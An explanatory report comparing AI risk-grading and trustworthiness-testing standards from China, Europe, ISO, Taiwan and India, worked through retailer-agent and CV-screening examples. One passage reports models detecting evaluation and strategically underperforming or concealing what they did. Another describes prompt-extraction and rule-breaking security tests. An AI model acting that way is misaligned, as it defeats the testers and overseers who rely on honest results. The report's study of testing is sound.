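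On these examples, the retailer's leak looks low, since exposing twenty addresses a month might lead to some vouchers for customers and a few angry reviews. But if the leak happens because the agent can open any customer's record, a criminal might find a way to make it export all 3 million, which looks severe. The flaw is the same in both cases, so the grade depends on which consequence the department considers when it fills in the form.

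CAICT also presented the examples as harmful effects on organisations, so the standard may well have separate criteria for individuals. It would need them to grade some leaks sensibly. For example, if a retailer's leak gave a customer's address to a violent former partner, the customer could be in serious danger while the retailer lost almost nothing.

CAICT's explanation describes grading risks by impact and does not mention probability, although the standard's table of assessment methods may include it. Grading by impact alone means companies don't have to estimate probability, which is difficult. But nearly every agent with access to a large database could have a severe impact in some scenario, however unlikely, so careful and careless companies may receive the same grade.

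Grading by impact also favours some fixes over others. If the retailer limits the agent to the record of the customer who has logged in, the worst possible leak shrinks from 3 million records to one, and the grade should fall. If it instead adds a filter that catches 99 per cent of wrongly disclosed addresses, leaks become much rarer, but a criminal who gets past the filter can still take all 3 million records, so the risk stays severe if impact alone determines the grade. This seems appropriate for an agent under attack, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

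### Unacceptable risks

The standard calls an unacceptable risk a "hidden danger" (*yinhuan*) and grades each one as major, moderate or general. In Chinese workplace safety, the term usually means a defect that could cause an accident, such as a blocked fire exit.

CAICT's explanation fits two readings of how the three classes relate to the four grades. In the first, severe, high and medium risks become major, moderate and general hidden dangers respectively, and low risks are acceptable, so the retailer could leave its monthly leak unfixed. In the second, the company decides separately whether a risk is acceptable, and even a low risk can be a hidden danger. The second reading makes more sense for personal data, because Chinese law requires a legal basis for disclosing it, and a company cannot create one by grading the disclosure as low risk.

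Under the second reading, though, someone still has to set the limit of acceptable risk. If the company sets it, the Chinese standard has the same weakness as the European draft, although its labels are better. The graders also have an interest in the result, because they belong to the departments that build or use the system.

### The checklist, the reports and the eight properties

Before the new standard, CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) had proposed that industry start with governance, then identify and assess risks, and then respond to them. The standard adds tools for this sequence that could help a company assessing an AI system for the first time: a table of assessment methods, a checklist for identifying risks, and templates for an assessment report and a response report.

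The checklist divides risks into categories, lists several sources of risk under each, and matches them with the controls a company should have. The category for the security of application services, for example, includes failing to tell people what a model can and cannot do, letting unlabelled false output spread widely, and processing personal information without consent. The retailer's leak arguably belongs under the last of these, since none of the exposed customers agreed to share an address with a stranger. The checklist is good at catching anticipated risks and makes companies' reports easier to compare, but it can also lead a department to stop looking for other risks once it has completed the list.

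The standard requires organisations to be able to control risks to eight properties of a system: reliability, controllability, safety, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy protection and accountability. For reliability, they must use a value-alignment mechanism, a way of steering the model's output towards intended goals and ethical norms. For transparency, they must mark AI-generated content with visible or hidden labels or watermarks. For accountability, they must have model audits that independently verify how the system runs and what it produces, with a channel for outside supervision.

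These requirements are only to have a mechanism, and CAICT's explanation gives no minimum success rate for any of the eight. A watermark that disappears when somebody crops the picture would still count. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard for generative AI services, does set pass marks for a model's output. The audit requirement could be the most useful part of YD/T 7173, because an auditor who reads a sample of the retailer's conversations might find the leak. The sample has to be large, though. At one leak in 2,000 conversations, an auditor who read 500 at random would have only about a 22 per cent chance of seeing one.

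### Grading the application

TC260 has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first edition contained only the idea of grading AI systems. According to SESEC, the second, released on 15 September 2025, added five levels of AI risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treated the second edition as a roadmap for future standards and saw in it a growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

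Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported the release of the third edition of the framework on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three criteria and matches safety measures to the resulting risk level. It has a three-page appendix on grading and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

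The retailer's scenario is ordinary customer service, which would suggest a fairly low level. A hospital using the same software to discuss test results would presumably get a higher one. The agent's intelligence raises the retailer's level, because the agent can look things up and issue refunds on its own. Serving 3 million customers also raises it.

If the retailer fixed the agent's leak, the scenario, intelligence and scale would stay the same, and so would the level. In practice, the framework's risk levels therefore come closer to grading the application than the risk. A company can use the level to estimate how much protection an application needs before it has found any fault, but the level is of little use for judging whether that protection works.

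The third edition is more useful for finding where the leak came from. Its classification of risks includes at least three possible causes. The retailer may have trained the model on old chat transcripts, so that the model's parameters contain customers' details that a user can extract. It may have given the agent more access to the database than the agent needs. Or the agent's long-term memory may carry one customer's details into another customer's conversation. Restricting database access would fix only the second problem. The retailer would have to retrain the model or block the output to fix the first, and keep customers' memories separate to fix the third.

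The framework is not law. In an interview carried by Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies, so a company has a reason to know its level even if it can't be fined for getting it wrong.

There is no obvious way to convert these five levels into the four grades of YD/T 7173. The framework uses "major" for the fourth of its five levels, while the industry standard uses it for the worst of its three classes of hidden danger. The retailer's agent could be a "considerable" risk under the framework because of its reach, yet contain a "low" risk under the industry standard because each leak does little damage to the business. Both results could be right, but a manager who saw them in the same report would need to know that they measure different things.

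### Grading the organisation

GB/T 46347-2025, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Capability Assessment* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets levels of capability for managing AI risk, with requirements for each, and describes how to evaluate an organisation against them. It came into force when it was published on 5 October 2025. A public extract contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and the first definitions, but does not give the number of levels.

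The assessment covers six areas. The English contents list calls the fourth simply "risk management", but it comes where risk treatment (choosing and applying controls) comes in the general process that the standard follows. In the retailer's case, an assessor might look for evidence of this kind:

| Area | Evidence relevant to the leak |
|---|---|
| Planning | Somebody is responsible for deciding which records the agent may open |
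| Communication | Customers' complaints about wrong addresses reach the engineers |
| Risk assessment | The company identified excessive access as a source of risk |
| Risk treatment | It chose a control and put it in place |
| Monitoring | Its logs show when the agent opens the wrong record |
| Review | It checked its other agents for the same fault |

A retailer that had a leak could still get a good grade if it found the fault within a day, fixed it and checked its other agents, while one that had avoided a leak only by luck could get a poor grade.

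An informative annex recommends weights for combining the results, but assessors are free to choose others, and their choice can change the level an organisation reaches. Suppose the retailer scores 95 each for planning, monitoring and review, 90 each for communication and risk assessment, and 45 for risk treatment, because it documents problems well but rarely fixes them. With equal weights, its average is 510 ÷ 6 = 85. If risk treatment counts double, the average falls to 555 ÷ 7, or about 79. If the threshold for the top level were 80, the retailer would reach it only with the equal weights. A buyer comparing two companies' scores therefore needs to know that the assessors used the same weights, and would learn more from the six separate results.

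CAICT has led work on a separate model with five maturity levels. Such models usually follow a design that Carnegie Mellon University developed for software companies in the late 1980s. At the first level, success depends on individual effort. At the third, the whole organisation follows defined processes, and at the fifth it uses measurements to keep improving them. An organisation normally has to meet all of a level's requirements to reach it. If CAICT's model works this way, a 45 for risk treatment would hold the retailer back however good its reports were, which would be an advantage over an average. But the levels only rank organisations, so moving from the second to the third does not mean that leaks have fallen by any particular amount.

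GB/T 46347 draws on ISO/IEC 23894 for process details and takes account of the risks listed in TC260's framework. It defines risk as ISO 31000 does, in terms of the organisation's own objectives. A retailer that cares mainly about avoiding fines could therefore score well while giving little thought to the people whose addresses it exposed.

The standard is meant for "assessors", a term its scope does not limit to outside bodies. The retailer's own staff, a customer or a certification company could presumably all use it, but their results would deserve different amounts of trust. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun described a system in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Li is from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to prepare the third edition of TC260's framework.

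### National standards in preparation

The largest gap is the lack of a national standard with a procedure for grading applications. The framework's three criteria leave so much to judgment that two assessors could easily disagree about whether a refund agent is "intelligent" enough to move up a level. SESEC reported in 2025 that TC260 was inviting experts to help develop such a standard, called *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. It is part of a wider programme of AI security standards to support the framework. SESEC also reported that TC260 took comments on a draft plan for the programme in January and February 2025.

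A different committee works on evaluating trustworthiness. TC28/SC42, the subcommittee for general AI technology, set up a working group on the subject in August 2020. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group* describes its task as research into testing techniques and evaluation methods for hardware, datasets, algorithms and complete systems. This is a broad research programme, not a specification that a laboratory could use to pass or fail the retailer's agent.

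MIIT has its own committee. The plan for setting it up, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, includes standards on identifying and preventing AI risks and places the secretariat at CAICT. TC260, TC28 and MIIT's committee all work on AI risk, so the mismatch between four grades and five levels is not very surprising. It will probably last unless one of the committees publishes a conversion table.

Wei, Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026) proposed a more detailed method for assessing the risks of large AI models in *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究*. It takes account of security capabilities, the types of data the model handles and its role in a particular business. They tried it on an application in the electricity industry. The role matters for the retailer too, because if the model only drafts replies for an employee, the employee has a chance to notice a stranger's address before the reply is sent.

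Yi and Yang (2026), in *Research on the Standardization of Data Security Risk Assessment*, argued that China needs a standard way to assess the data-security risks of generative AI. Their assessment would cover how a company processes data, its management rules, its technical safeguards and its protection of personal information. For example, if a chatbot exposed customers' addresses, an assessor would trace them from the database to the chat window. This seems a better way to find the leak than asking whether the company has a risk policy.

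### A high score and the next system

Suppose the retailer gets a high capability score and then builds a second agent to negotiate prices with suppliers. The score is some evidence that this agent will be safer than one built by a low-scoring rival. Many of the same people will build it, using the same procedures, and a company that logs its agents' actions and reads complaints will tend to find faults sooner.

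The evidence is stronger the more similar the new agent is to the old one. The retailer has learned to stop an agent from showing one customer another's address. The new agent negotiates, so it could reveal the highest price the company will pay or sign a contract it should not. Staff with good general habits may foresee these risks, but the assessor who scored them had no negotiating agent to examine.

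Tests that used to work can also fail on more capable models. TC260's third edition cites industry reports of models that detected they were being evaluated and then strategically performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better result. If the retailer's new agent is built on such a model, the company could follow its testing procedure perfectly and still get a misleading result. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) acknowledges that safety testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods do not fit AI well. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, told CNR that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

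Past results would be a useful check on the score. *《企业风险管理有效性评价指南》国家标准发布* (Wan, November 2026) describes a new national standard, for companies in general, that evaluates whether a company's risk management is effective. Assessors look at the company's past performance, its management system, its current exposure to losses, its ability to withstand them, and the confidence of the people who deal with it. For past performance, they would generally look at at least five periods or five projects. They then rate the company's risk management effective, basically effective or ineffective. The six areas in GB/T 46347 mostly correspond to just one of these five dimensions, the management system.

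Five AI projects without a serious leak rule out only the very worst performers, and only if the company would have noticed its leaks. If each project has a 20 per cent chance of a serious leak, independently of the others, the chance of five clean projects is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Even if the chance of a leak were 45 per cent per project, about one company in 20 would get through five without one.

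Someone would have to follow organisations after their assessments to find out how well capability scores predict problems with their systems. For example, if 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers each released a new system, and 5 of the high scorers' systems and 15 of the low scorers' leaked personal data within a year, buyers would have good reason to prefer high scorers. They would still need to test the system they were buying, because some high scorers' systems leaked too.

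## How do standards turn "trustworthy" into something that can be tested?

A buyer who wants to test an AI system, and not only the company behind it, has to get from the word "trustworthy" to a number. For example, the company that sells the CV-screening program could test it for fairness in these steps:

| Step | In the CV company's fairness test |
|---|---|
| Property | Fairness |
| Sub-property | Men and women have similar chances of selection |
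| Metric | The women's selection rate divided by the men's |
| Test data | 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women |
| Procedure | Run every application with the same settings and the same cut-off score |
| Pass mark | At least 0.80 |
| Report | The result, its margin of error, and the version of the program |

Most standards cover some of these steps and leave the others, most often setting the pass mark, to whoever runs the test.

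### Defining the word

ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 is a vocabulary document that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, the definition applies to systems and their services, and the document also includes a selection of related characteristics. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the characteristics that matter depend on the system, its data and its setting.

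The expectations also depend on which stakeholders count. An employer expects the CV program to produce a good shortlist quickly, and an applicant expects a fair reading of her application. The program could meet the employer's expectation and fail the applicant's, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

ISO/IEC 25059 breaks quality down into parts. Voting on the draft of its second edition, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), closed on 12 March 2026. The draft starts from a general software quality model with nine characteristics, such as reliability and security, and adds six sub-characteristics for AI. For example, it places robustness under reliability and transparency under "interaction capability".

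The draft lists fairness under "societal and ethical risk mitigation" in a note to its separate model of quality in use, but not in its table of product quality. A company that worked carefully through the product table could therefore measure its CV program's robustness, capacity and ease of installation without comparing its results for men and women.

The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its correctness "under any circumstances". No laboratory can test every circumstance, so the tester has to decide which to include. CEN also warns that more of a quality is not always better. A system that adapts strongly to its own past choices can become more likely to produce unhelpful results, as the CV program might if it kept learning from its own shortlists.

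According to its scope, the draft provides consistent terms and a list that a company can use to check its own requirements for gaps. The draft's table of contents has no clause on metrics or thresholds.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

GB/T 45288.2-2025, China's recommended national standard on testing large AI models, contains formulas for the most common metrics. These formulas work equally well for the CV program. Suppose the company runs 2,000 applications through the program, and experienced recruiters judge the same applications without seeing its decisions.

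| | Recruiters: qualified | Recruiters: not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Program selects | 432 (true positives, TP) | 108 (false positives, FP) |
| Program rejects | 288 (false negatives, FN) | 1,172 (true negatives, TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right:

(TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 1,604 ÷ 2,000 = 0.802

Precision is the share of selected applicants who were qualified, and recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the program selected:

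Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 432 ÷ 540 = 0.80

Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 432 ÷ 720 = 0.60

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.96 ÷ 1.40 = 0.69

An accuracy of 0.802 has to be judged against the 0.64 that a program would score by rejecting everybody, because 1,280 of the 2,000 applicants were not qualified. If only 40 had been qualified, rejecting everybody would score 0.98. The Chinese standard notes that accuracy is unreliable when one class is much larger than the other. The failure shows up in recall, which would be zero because the program would find none of the qualified applicants.

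F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A recruiter with little time may care more about precision, because she wastes an interview on each unqualified person on the shortlist. The 288 qualified applicants whom the program rejected would care more about recall. A company can reasonably use F1, but in doing so it makes a choice between these people's interests, possibly without noticing.

### China's test method for large models

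GB/T 45288.2 came into force on 28 February 2025. According to its introduction, developers had released more than a hundred large models and leaderboards, and users struggled to judge which products were good. The standard lists 46 typical tasks, 30 for understanding and 16 for generating content. They include extracting facts from a text, recognising a speaker's voice and making a video from a written description.

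The tasks used to test a model depend on the kinds of data it handles. A text-only model is tested on 12 basic tasks, including summarising, translating and holding a conversation, and five "enhanced" ones, including mathematics and writing code. It has to pass the basic evaluation before the enhanced one. But the standard doesn't define "pass", so each tester has to choose a pass mark or do without one.

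The standard requires at least 200 test items for each ability within a task. Text classification, for instance, covers five abilities, including detecting whether a passage is positive or negative, so a full test of that task needs at least 1,000 items. The tester has to combine public datasets with new ones, update them regularly, cover a range of backgrounds and subjects, and protect people's privacy. The tester runs the whole set three times and averages the results.

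A test of 200 questions has a margin of error of several percentage points, as with the 200 patients in the X-ray example. Running the same questions three times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the chance that these 200 happened to be easy. Because each laboratory also writes some of its own questions, two laboratories could follow the standard exactly and give the same model noticeably different scores.

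Generated text is harder to mark, because a good answer can take many forms. For translation, the standard uses BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in the model's output also appear in a reference translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of matching sequences of n words, wₙ is the weight given to that length, and BP is a penalty for output that is too short.

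The standard also gives a formula for Rouge-L, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the reference gives recall (R), and dividing it by the length of the model's answer gives precision (P). The score is then:

Rouge-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β²P)

With β at its default value of 1, this is the same calculation as F1. Suppose the reference answer is "The company hired five engineers" and the model writes "The company never hired five engineers". All five reference words appear in order, so R is 1 and P is 5 ÷ 6. The model's answer scores 0.91 out of 1 even though it means the opposite of the reference.

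People therefore grade most generated content. They give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and further scores for relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, instruction-following, truthfulness and harmfulness. The standard describes what each score means, which should help graders agree. It also requires the tester to train the graders and check their results for inconsistencies.

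The score descriptions are not consistent across dimensions, though. A 3 for relevance means that at least 60 per cent of the content fits the request. A 3 for completeness means that 60 per cent of the information is missing, which most people would consider much worse. So two models that average 3 on different dimensions may differ a lot in quality.

Averages also hide rare failures. If 190 of 200 answers get the best harmfulness score, 5, and the other ten get a 1, the mean is still 4.8, but that many seriously harmful answers would be unacceptable from a customer-service chatbot.

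Harm scores also depend on the country where the test takes place. In China, graders mark an answer down for violence or discrimination, as testers in most countries would, but also for content that conflicts with the country's "core socialist values". A European laboratory using the same scale and arithmetic could therefore get a different score.

A tester may also use another large model as the judge, which makes it practical to mark thousands of answers. The standard then requires clear scoring rules and human checks, and suggests using several models to check each other. If the judges learned from similar data, however, they may share the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the marks are correct.

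### Testing robustness by sampling

A program can do well on tidy test data and badly on the applications people actually send. The ISO/IEC 24029 series addresses this problem for neural networks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) gives an overview, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and is still a draft.

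Under the draft, the tester first describes the system's intended domain, meaning the inputs it should be able to handle. ISO/IEC gives the example of speech recognition for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise and a cheap microphone are difficult conditions within that domain, but Austrian German is outside it. Testing the system on Austrian speakers can still show a customer what to expect, even though the developer never promised that it would understand them. For the CV program, the domain would include CVs with spelling mistakes but not CVs in a language it was not built for.

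The simplest measure is the drop in performance:

Drop = performance in normal conditions − performance in difficult conditions

Suppose the company adds typing errors to its 2,000 applications and runs them again. Of the 1,604 decisions that were right, 100 become wrong, and of the 396 that were wrong, 80 become right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, from 0.802 to 0.792.

The draft also describes a direct test, in which the tester makes a change that should not matter and counts how often the output changes. The typing errors changed 180 of 2,000 decisions, or 9 per cent. If the company had set limits of 2 points for the drop and 5 per cent for changed decisions, the program would pass the first test and fail the second. For typing errors the second test seems better, because wrongly accepting one applicant does not make up for rejecting another over a typing error.

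ISO/IEC sets quite detailed rules for the data. The tester can change ordinary examples automatically, as the CV company did, collect pairs that differ in only one respect, or compare a normal dataset with a difficult one. Where possible, the tester has to measure each disturbance separately and also try meaningful combinations, because a program that copes with typing errors alone and an unusual layout alone may still fail on a CV that has both.

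Testing continues after release. The company must regularly collect new data and check the system's results on it against the same thresholds, more often if the risks are higher. It must also check whether moving the network to different hardware has changed its behaviour, because the new hardware may round numbers differently. If the system keeps learning, the company must test it on both old and new data, to see whether learning from this year's CVs has made it worse at reading last year's.

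Some of the draft's other measures are weaker. One uses a model's certainty in its answers, on the theory that high certainty suggests robustness, but a model can be certain and wrong. Two more estimate robustness from the geometry of the data or of the model's outputs. The draft recommends these only for comparing models, so they could show that one CV program was more robust than another, but not that either was robust enough.

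### Proof and sampling compared

A formal method can cover every value in a range. Suppose an applicant scored 70 on an aptitude test, and the company wants to know whether a small measurement error could change the program's decision. A successful proof would show that no score between 69 and 71, including fractions, changes the decision. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes Part 2 as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods.

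The proof applies only to the range and the applicant in question. It is also hard to define a mathematical range for something like "a CV with a confusing layout", and some formal methods cannot settle every question. Sampling can test far more varied inputs and produce concrete examples of failure, but it offers no guarantee. If the company tried 3,000 random variations and found no failures, it could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for such variations was below about 0.1 per cent.

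Random sampling may be good enough for accidental errors, but it is much less reassuring against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one variation that works and has no reason to search at random. For attacks, the draft suggests setting a limit on how much an attacker may change an input, using known attack methods to look for the most damaging change within that limit, and counting the errors. Proof and sampling work well together, with proof for the few ranges where a failure would matter most and sampling for everything else.

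### Who sets the robustness threshold?

ISO/IEC's draft requires the company to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain and established good practice, but suggests no number. The system counts as robust if the drop or the failure rate is below the threshold. A company that has not set one at the outset may do so during development, taking into account how the system performs at that point. Engineers often need a first measurement to know what is realistic, but the company could then fit the threshold to the result, as with the risk limits under prEN 18228. The main safeguard would be the justification the company has to write.

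*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on the use, the data and the model, so a tester has to ask which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand. The paper criticises the standards planned for the AI Act for being too general, although the Commission's request recognised that providers need a range of technical options. It proposes standards in several layers, so that the details can vary with the context.

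This argument is convincing for the choice of disturbances, because a list written for programs that process CVs would be useless for a car camera, which has to cope with fog. It is weaker against general rules on procedure, because setting the threshold in advance, testing disturbances in combination and publishing the failures would be good practice in both cases.

### Europe's accuracy and robustness standards start again

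The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, originally planned to cover both in Part 2 of prEN 18229, its "AI trustworthiness framework". ISS, the Serbian standards body, recorded the close of comments on that version on 6 January 2026.

By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had its own part, and Portail Qualité's list did not include accuracy or robustness. On 4 August, DIN registered accuracy as a new Part 4 and robustness as Part 5.

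| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft; public enquiry began in May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft; German edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project registered in August 2026; no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | Project registered in August 2026; no draft listed |

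Some official pages are out of date. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below the title describes transparency, which is also the subject StandICT.eu lists for it. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also refers readers of its robustness guide to Part 2, so a company that ordered the document on that advice would get a text on a different subject.

The parts that most need metrics are therefore the furthest from completion. StandICT.eu gives the scope of Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, not specific to any sector. A standard with that scope could guide the CV company in choosing and reporting an accuracy metric, but it is unlikely to set a minimum score. Separate drafts cover evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281) and managing bias (prEN 18283).

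The logging part shows that a requirement can be testable without a metric. Under the draft on iTeh Standards, an AI system must record events automatically throughout its life, and an assessor can check this by looking at the records. The provider must also consider what harm could occur and, if it would be irreversible, keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute it. Suppose a CV program misreads an application, and the rejected applicant learns this only a year later, when she can no longer get the job. A provider that had deleted the logs after six months would probably fail this requirement.

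### Measuring the data

A tester can also examine the data before anybody trains a model on it. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, published 18 metrics for this purpose in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026). Each has a definition and a formula, and the qualities they measure include completeness, accuracy, timeliness, anonymity, label quality and two forms of bias. The document is a technical report and sets no binding requirements, though ETSI recommends turning the definitions into a binding specification and developing standard test methods.

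A completeness score can depend heavily on the details of its formula. In ETSI's example, a company wants to predict when a pump will fail. Its dataset has five records, each with a time, a pump number and three sensor readings. Three of the 25 values are missing, so the dataset is 22 ÷ 25 = 88 per cent complete.

But the time and the pump number are always recorded, and they are little help in telling whether the pump is failing. If the company counts only the sensor readings, completeness is 12 ÷ 15 = 80 per cent. If it counts only the records with nothing missing, the figure is 2 ÷ 5 = 40 per cent. All three figures are correct, so a buyer who sees "88 per cent complete" needs to know what the seller counted.

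*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the developers of the metrics tried them on two public datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines were complete, accurate and steady over time. A US census dataset, which researchers have long used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, did much worse. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals, and the dataset held sensitive information in plain text.

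About 31 per cent of the men in the census data were high earners, compared with about 11 per cent of the women. ETSI treats a gap of this size as a warning sign of bias. The warning is useful, but a dataset without the gap might be less accurate, because men in the United States did earn more than women. Whether the gap is a problem depends on how the data are used. An economist studying unequal pay needs it, but a bank that trained a lending model on the same data could treat women as worse customers because employers had paid them less.

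The engine data and the census data also needed different checks. The engine data didn't need a privacy check, and the census data didn't need to be updated every second. A total score would mean little unless the company first chose which of the 18 metrics suited its purpose.

### Test designs in Taiwan and India

Taiwan's Administration for Digital Industries published a draft of a voluntary guide in March 2024, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*, for companies in five industries, including telecommunications and broadcasting. The guide borrows four risk levels from the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft, and recommends testing high-risk language models. It names ten properties but describes tests for only five: accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness.

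The tests are concrete enough for a small company to run. To test security, the tester sends the model text designed to make it reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules. To test privacy, the tester asks the model questions and searches the answers for anything in the format of an identity, phone or credit-card number. The developer also has to disclose settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are, because a second tester who doesn't know them might get different results from the same model.

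The Taiwanese guide defines accuracy as closeness to the true result, but its accuracy test checks only whether the model uses vocabulary typical of Taiwan. A model that gave the wrong date for an election could pass if it used Taiwanese vocabulary. The check is sensible because most Chinese text comes from outside Taiwan, but a buyer who saw only "accuracy: passed" would be misled.

To test fairness, the tester changes a characteristic of the person in a question and checks whether the answer stays the same. The guide lists 16 characteristics, including race, age, pregnancy and family care. The test would catch a CV-screening program that scored "Mr Chen" above an otherwise identical "Ms Chen", but not one that ignored names and penalised career gaps, because changing the name would leave the gap in place. Some answers should also change, such as a model's advice about a medicine when the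 patient is pregnant.

The guide gives no pass marks, so it does not settle how many changed answers a model may give before it counts as unfair.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the telecommunications ministry, has issued a voluntary standard devoted to fairness, TEC 57050:2023. It has three stages: assessing the risk of bias, choosing metrics and thresholds, and testing. This order is good because the people involved must agree on what counts as unfair before they see the results.

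### Where each document stops

Apart from the Indian standard, these documents differ more in what they leave out than in how they define trustworthiness.

| Document | Metric | Test data | Procedure | Pass mark | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | No | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (draft) | No | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Several | Rules for choosing it | Yes | Company sets it in advance | Company must document its choices |
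| GB/T 45288.2-2025 | Formulas | At least 200 items per ability | Yes | "Pass" not defined | Contents not specified |
| ETSI TR 104 180 | 18, with formulas | Two trial datasets | Standard test methods proposed for later | No binding mark | No requirements |
| Taiwanese guide (draft) | Simple checks of output | Types of question | Yes, for five properties | No | Tester views results on screen |

Raza and colleagues propose converting each test result into a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), with a confidence interval. They report eight dimensions separately, so that a high score in mathematics cannot offset a low one in safety. Certain results also override the normal scoring. For example, if an AI agent takes unsafe actions in at least 20 per cent of cases, its safety band is 0 regardless of its other results.

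The override deals with the problem of averages in the Chinese grading scale, but its 20 per cent threshold is open to argument. An agent that took unsafe actions in 19 per cent of cases would escape the override, although most people would not trust it with their bank account. Its ordinary safety score might still be poor, and the proposal has not yet been tried in different settings. Still, critics can dispute a specific figure more easily than a vague term such as "appropriate".

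### The same result passes one rule and fails another

The CV company's 2,000 test applications came from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The program selected 300 of the men and 240 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.24. There are two obvious ways to compare them:

Difference = 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points

Ratio = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80

One customer uses the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. It generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The program passes because its ratio is exactly 0.80. Another customer allows selection rates to differ by no more than 5 percentage points, so the program fails.

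Neither result is secure, because the true values could easily be on the other side of either rule's limit. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points for the difference and from about 0.69 to 0.93 for the ratio. If the program had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.797 and it would have failed both rules. The interval for the difference excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Under the American guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as evidence of discrimination if it is statistically and practically significant.

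How selective an employer is also affects the two rules differently. If the program selected 3 per cent of men and 2.4 per cent of women, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the difference would be only 0.6 points, well within the 5-point limit. If it selected 90 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women, the difference would still be 6 points, but the ratio would rise to 0.93. A 5-point limit is therefore almost useless for a job that few applicants get, because a program could select 4 per cent of men and no women and still pass.

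### Why choosing the metric is a value judgement

Selection rates take no account of who was qualified. Suppose the recruiters judged 400 of the men and 320 of the women to be qualified, and the program selected 240 of those men and 192 of those women. The other 60 men and 48 women it selected were not qualified. The metrics then give different answers about the same decisions:

| Metric | Men | Women |
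|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The program favours men when judged by selection rate. Its recall is equal for both sexes, because a qualified woman has the same chance of being selected as a qualified man. Its accuracy is higher for women, mainly because the recruiters considered more of them unqualified and the program is good at rejecting unqualified people. A salesperson could truthfully call it "more accurate for women".

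Recall depends on the recruiters' opinion of who was qualified, although it looks like the fairest measure because it compares people who deserve the same treatment. Suppose the recruiters had marked down women with career gaps, and 80 women rejected by both the recruiters and the program were able to do the job. Counting them would bring the number of qualified women to 400, of whom the program selected 192, so recall for women would be 0.48 instead of 0.60. The test would have missed this unfairness because the recruiters had wrongly rejected the same women as the program.

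Equal selection rates avoid this dependence on the recruiters. But if the recruiters were right, the company would have to select 60 more women, or fewer men, to remove a gap that reflected a real difference between these particular applicants. Using a lower cut-off for women might also break the law in some countries.

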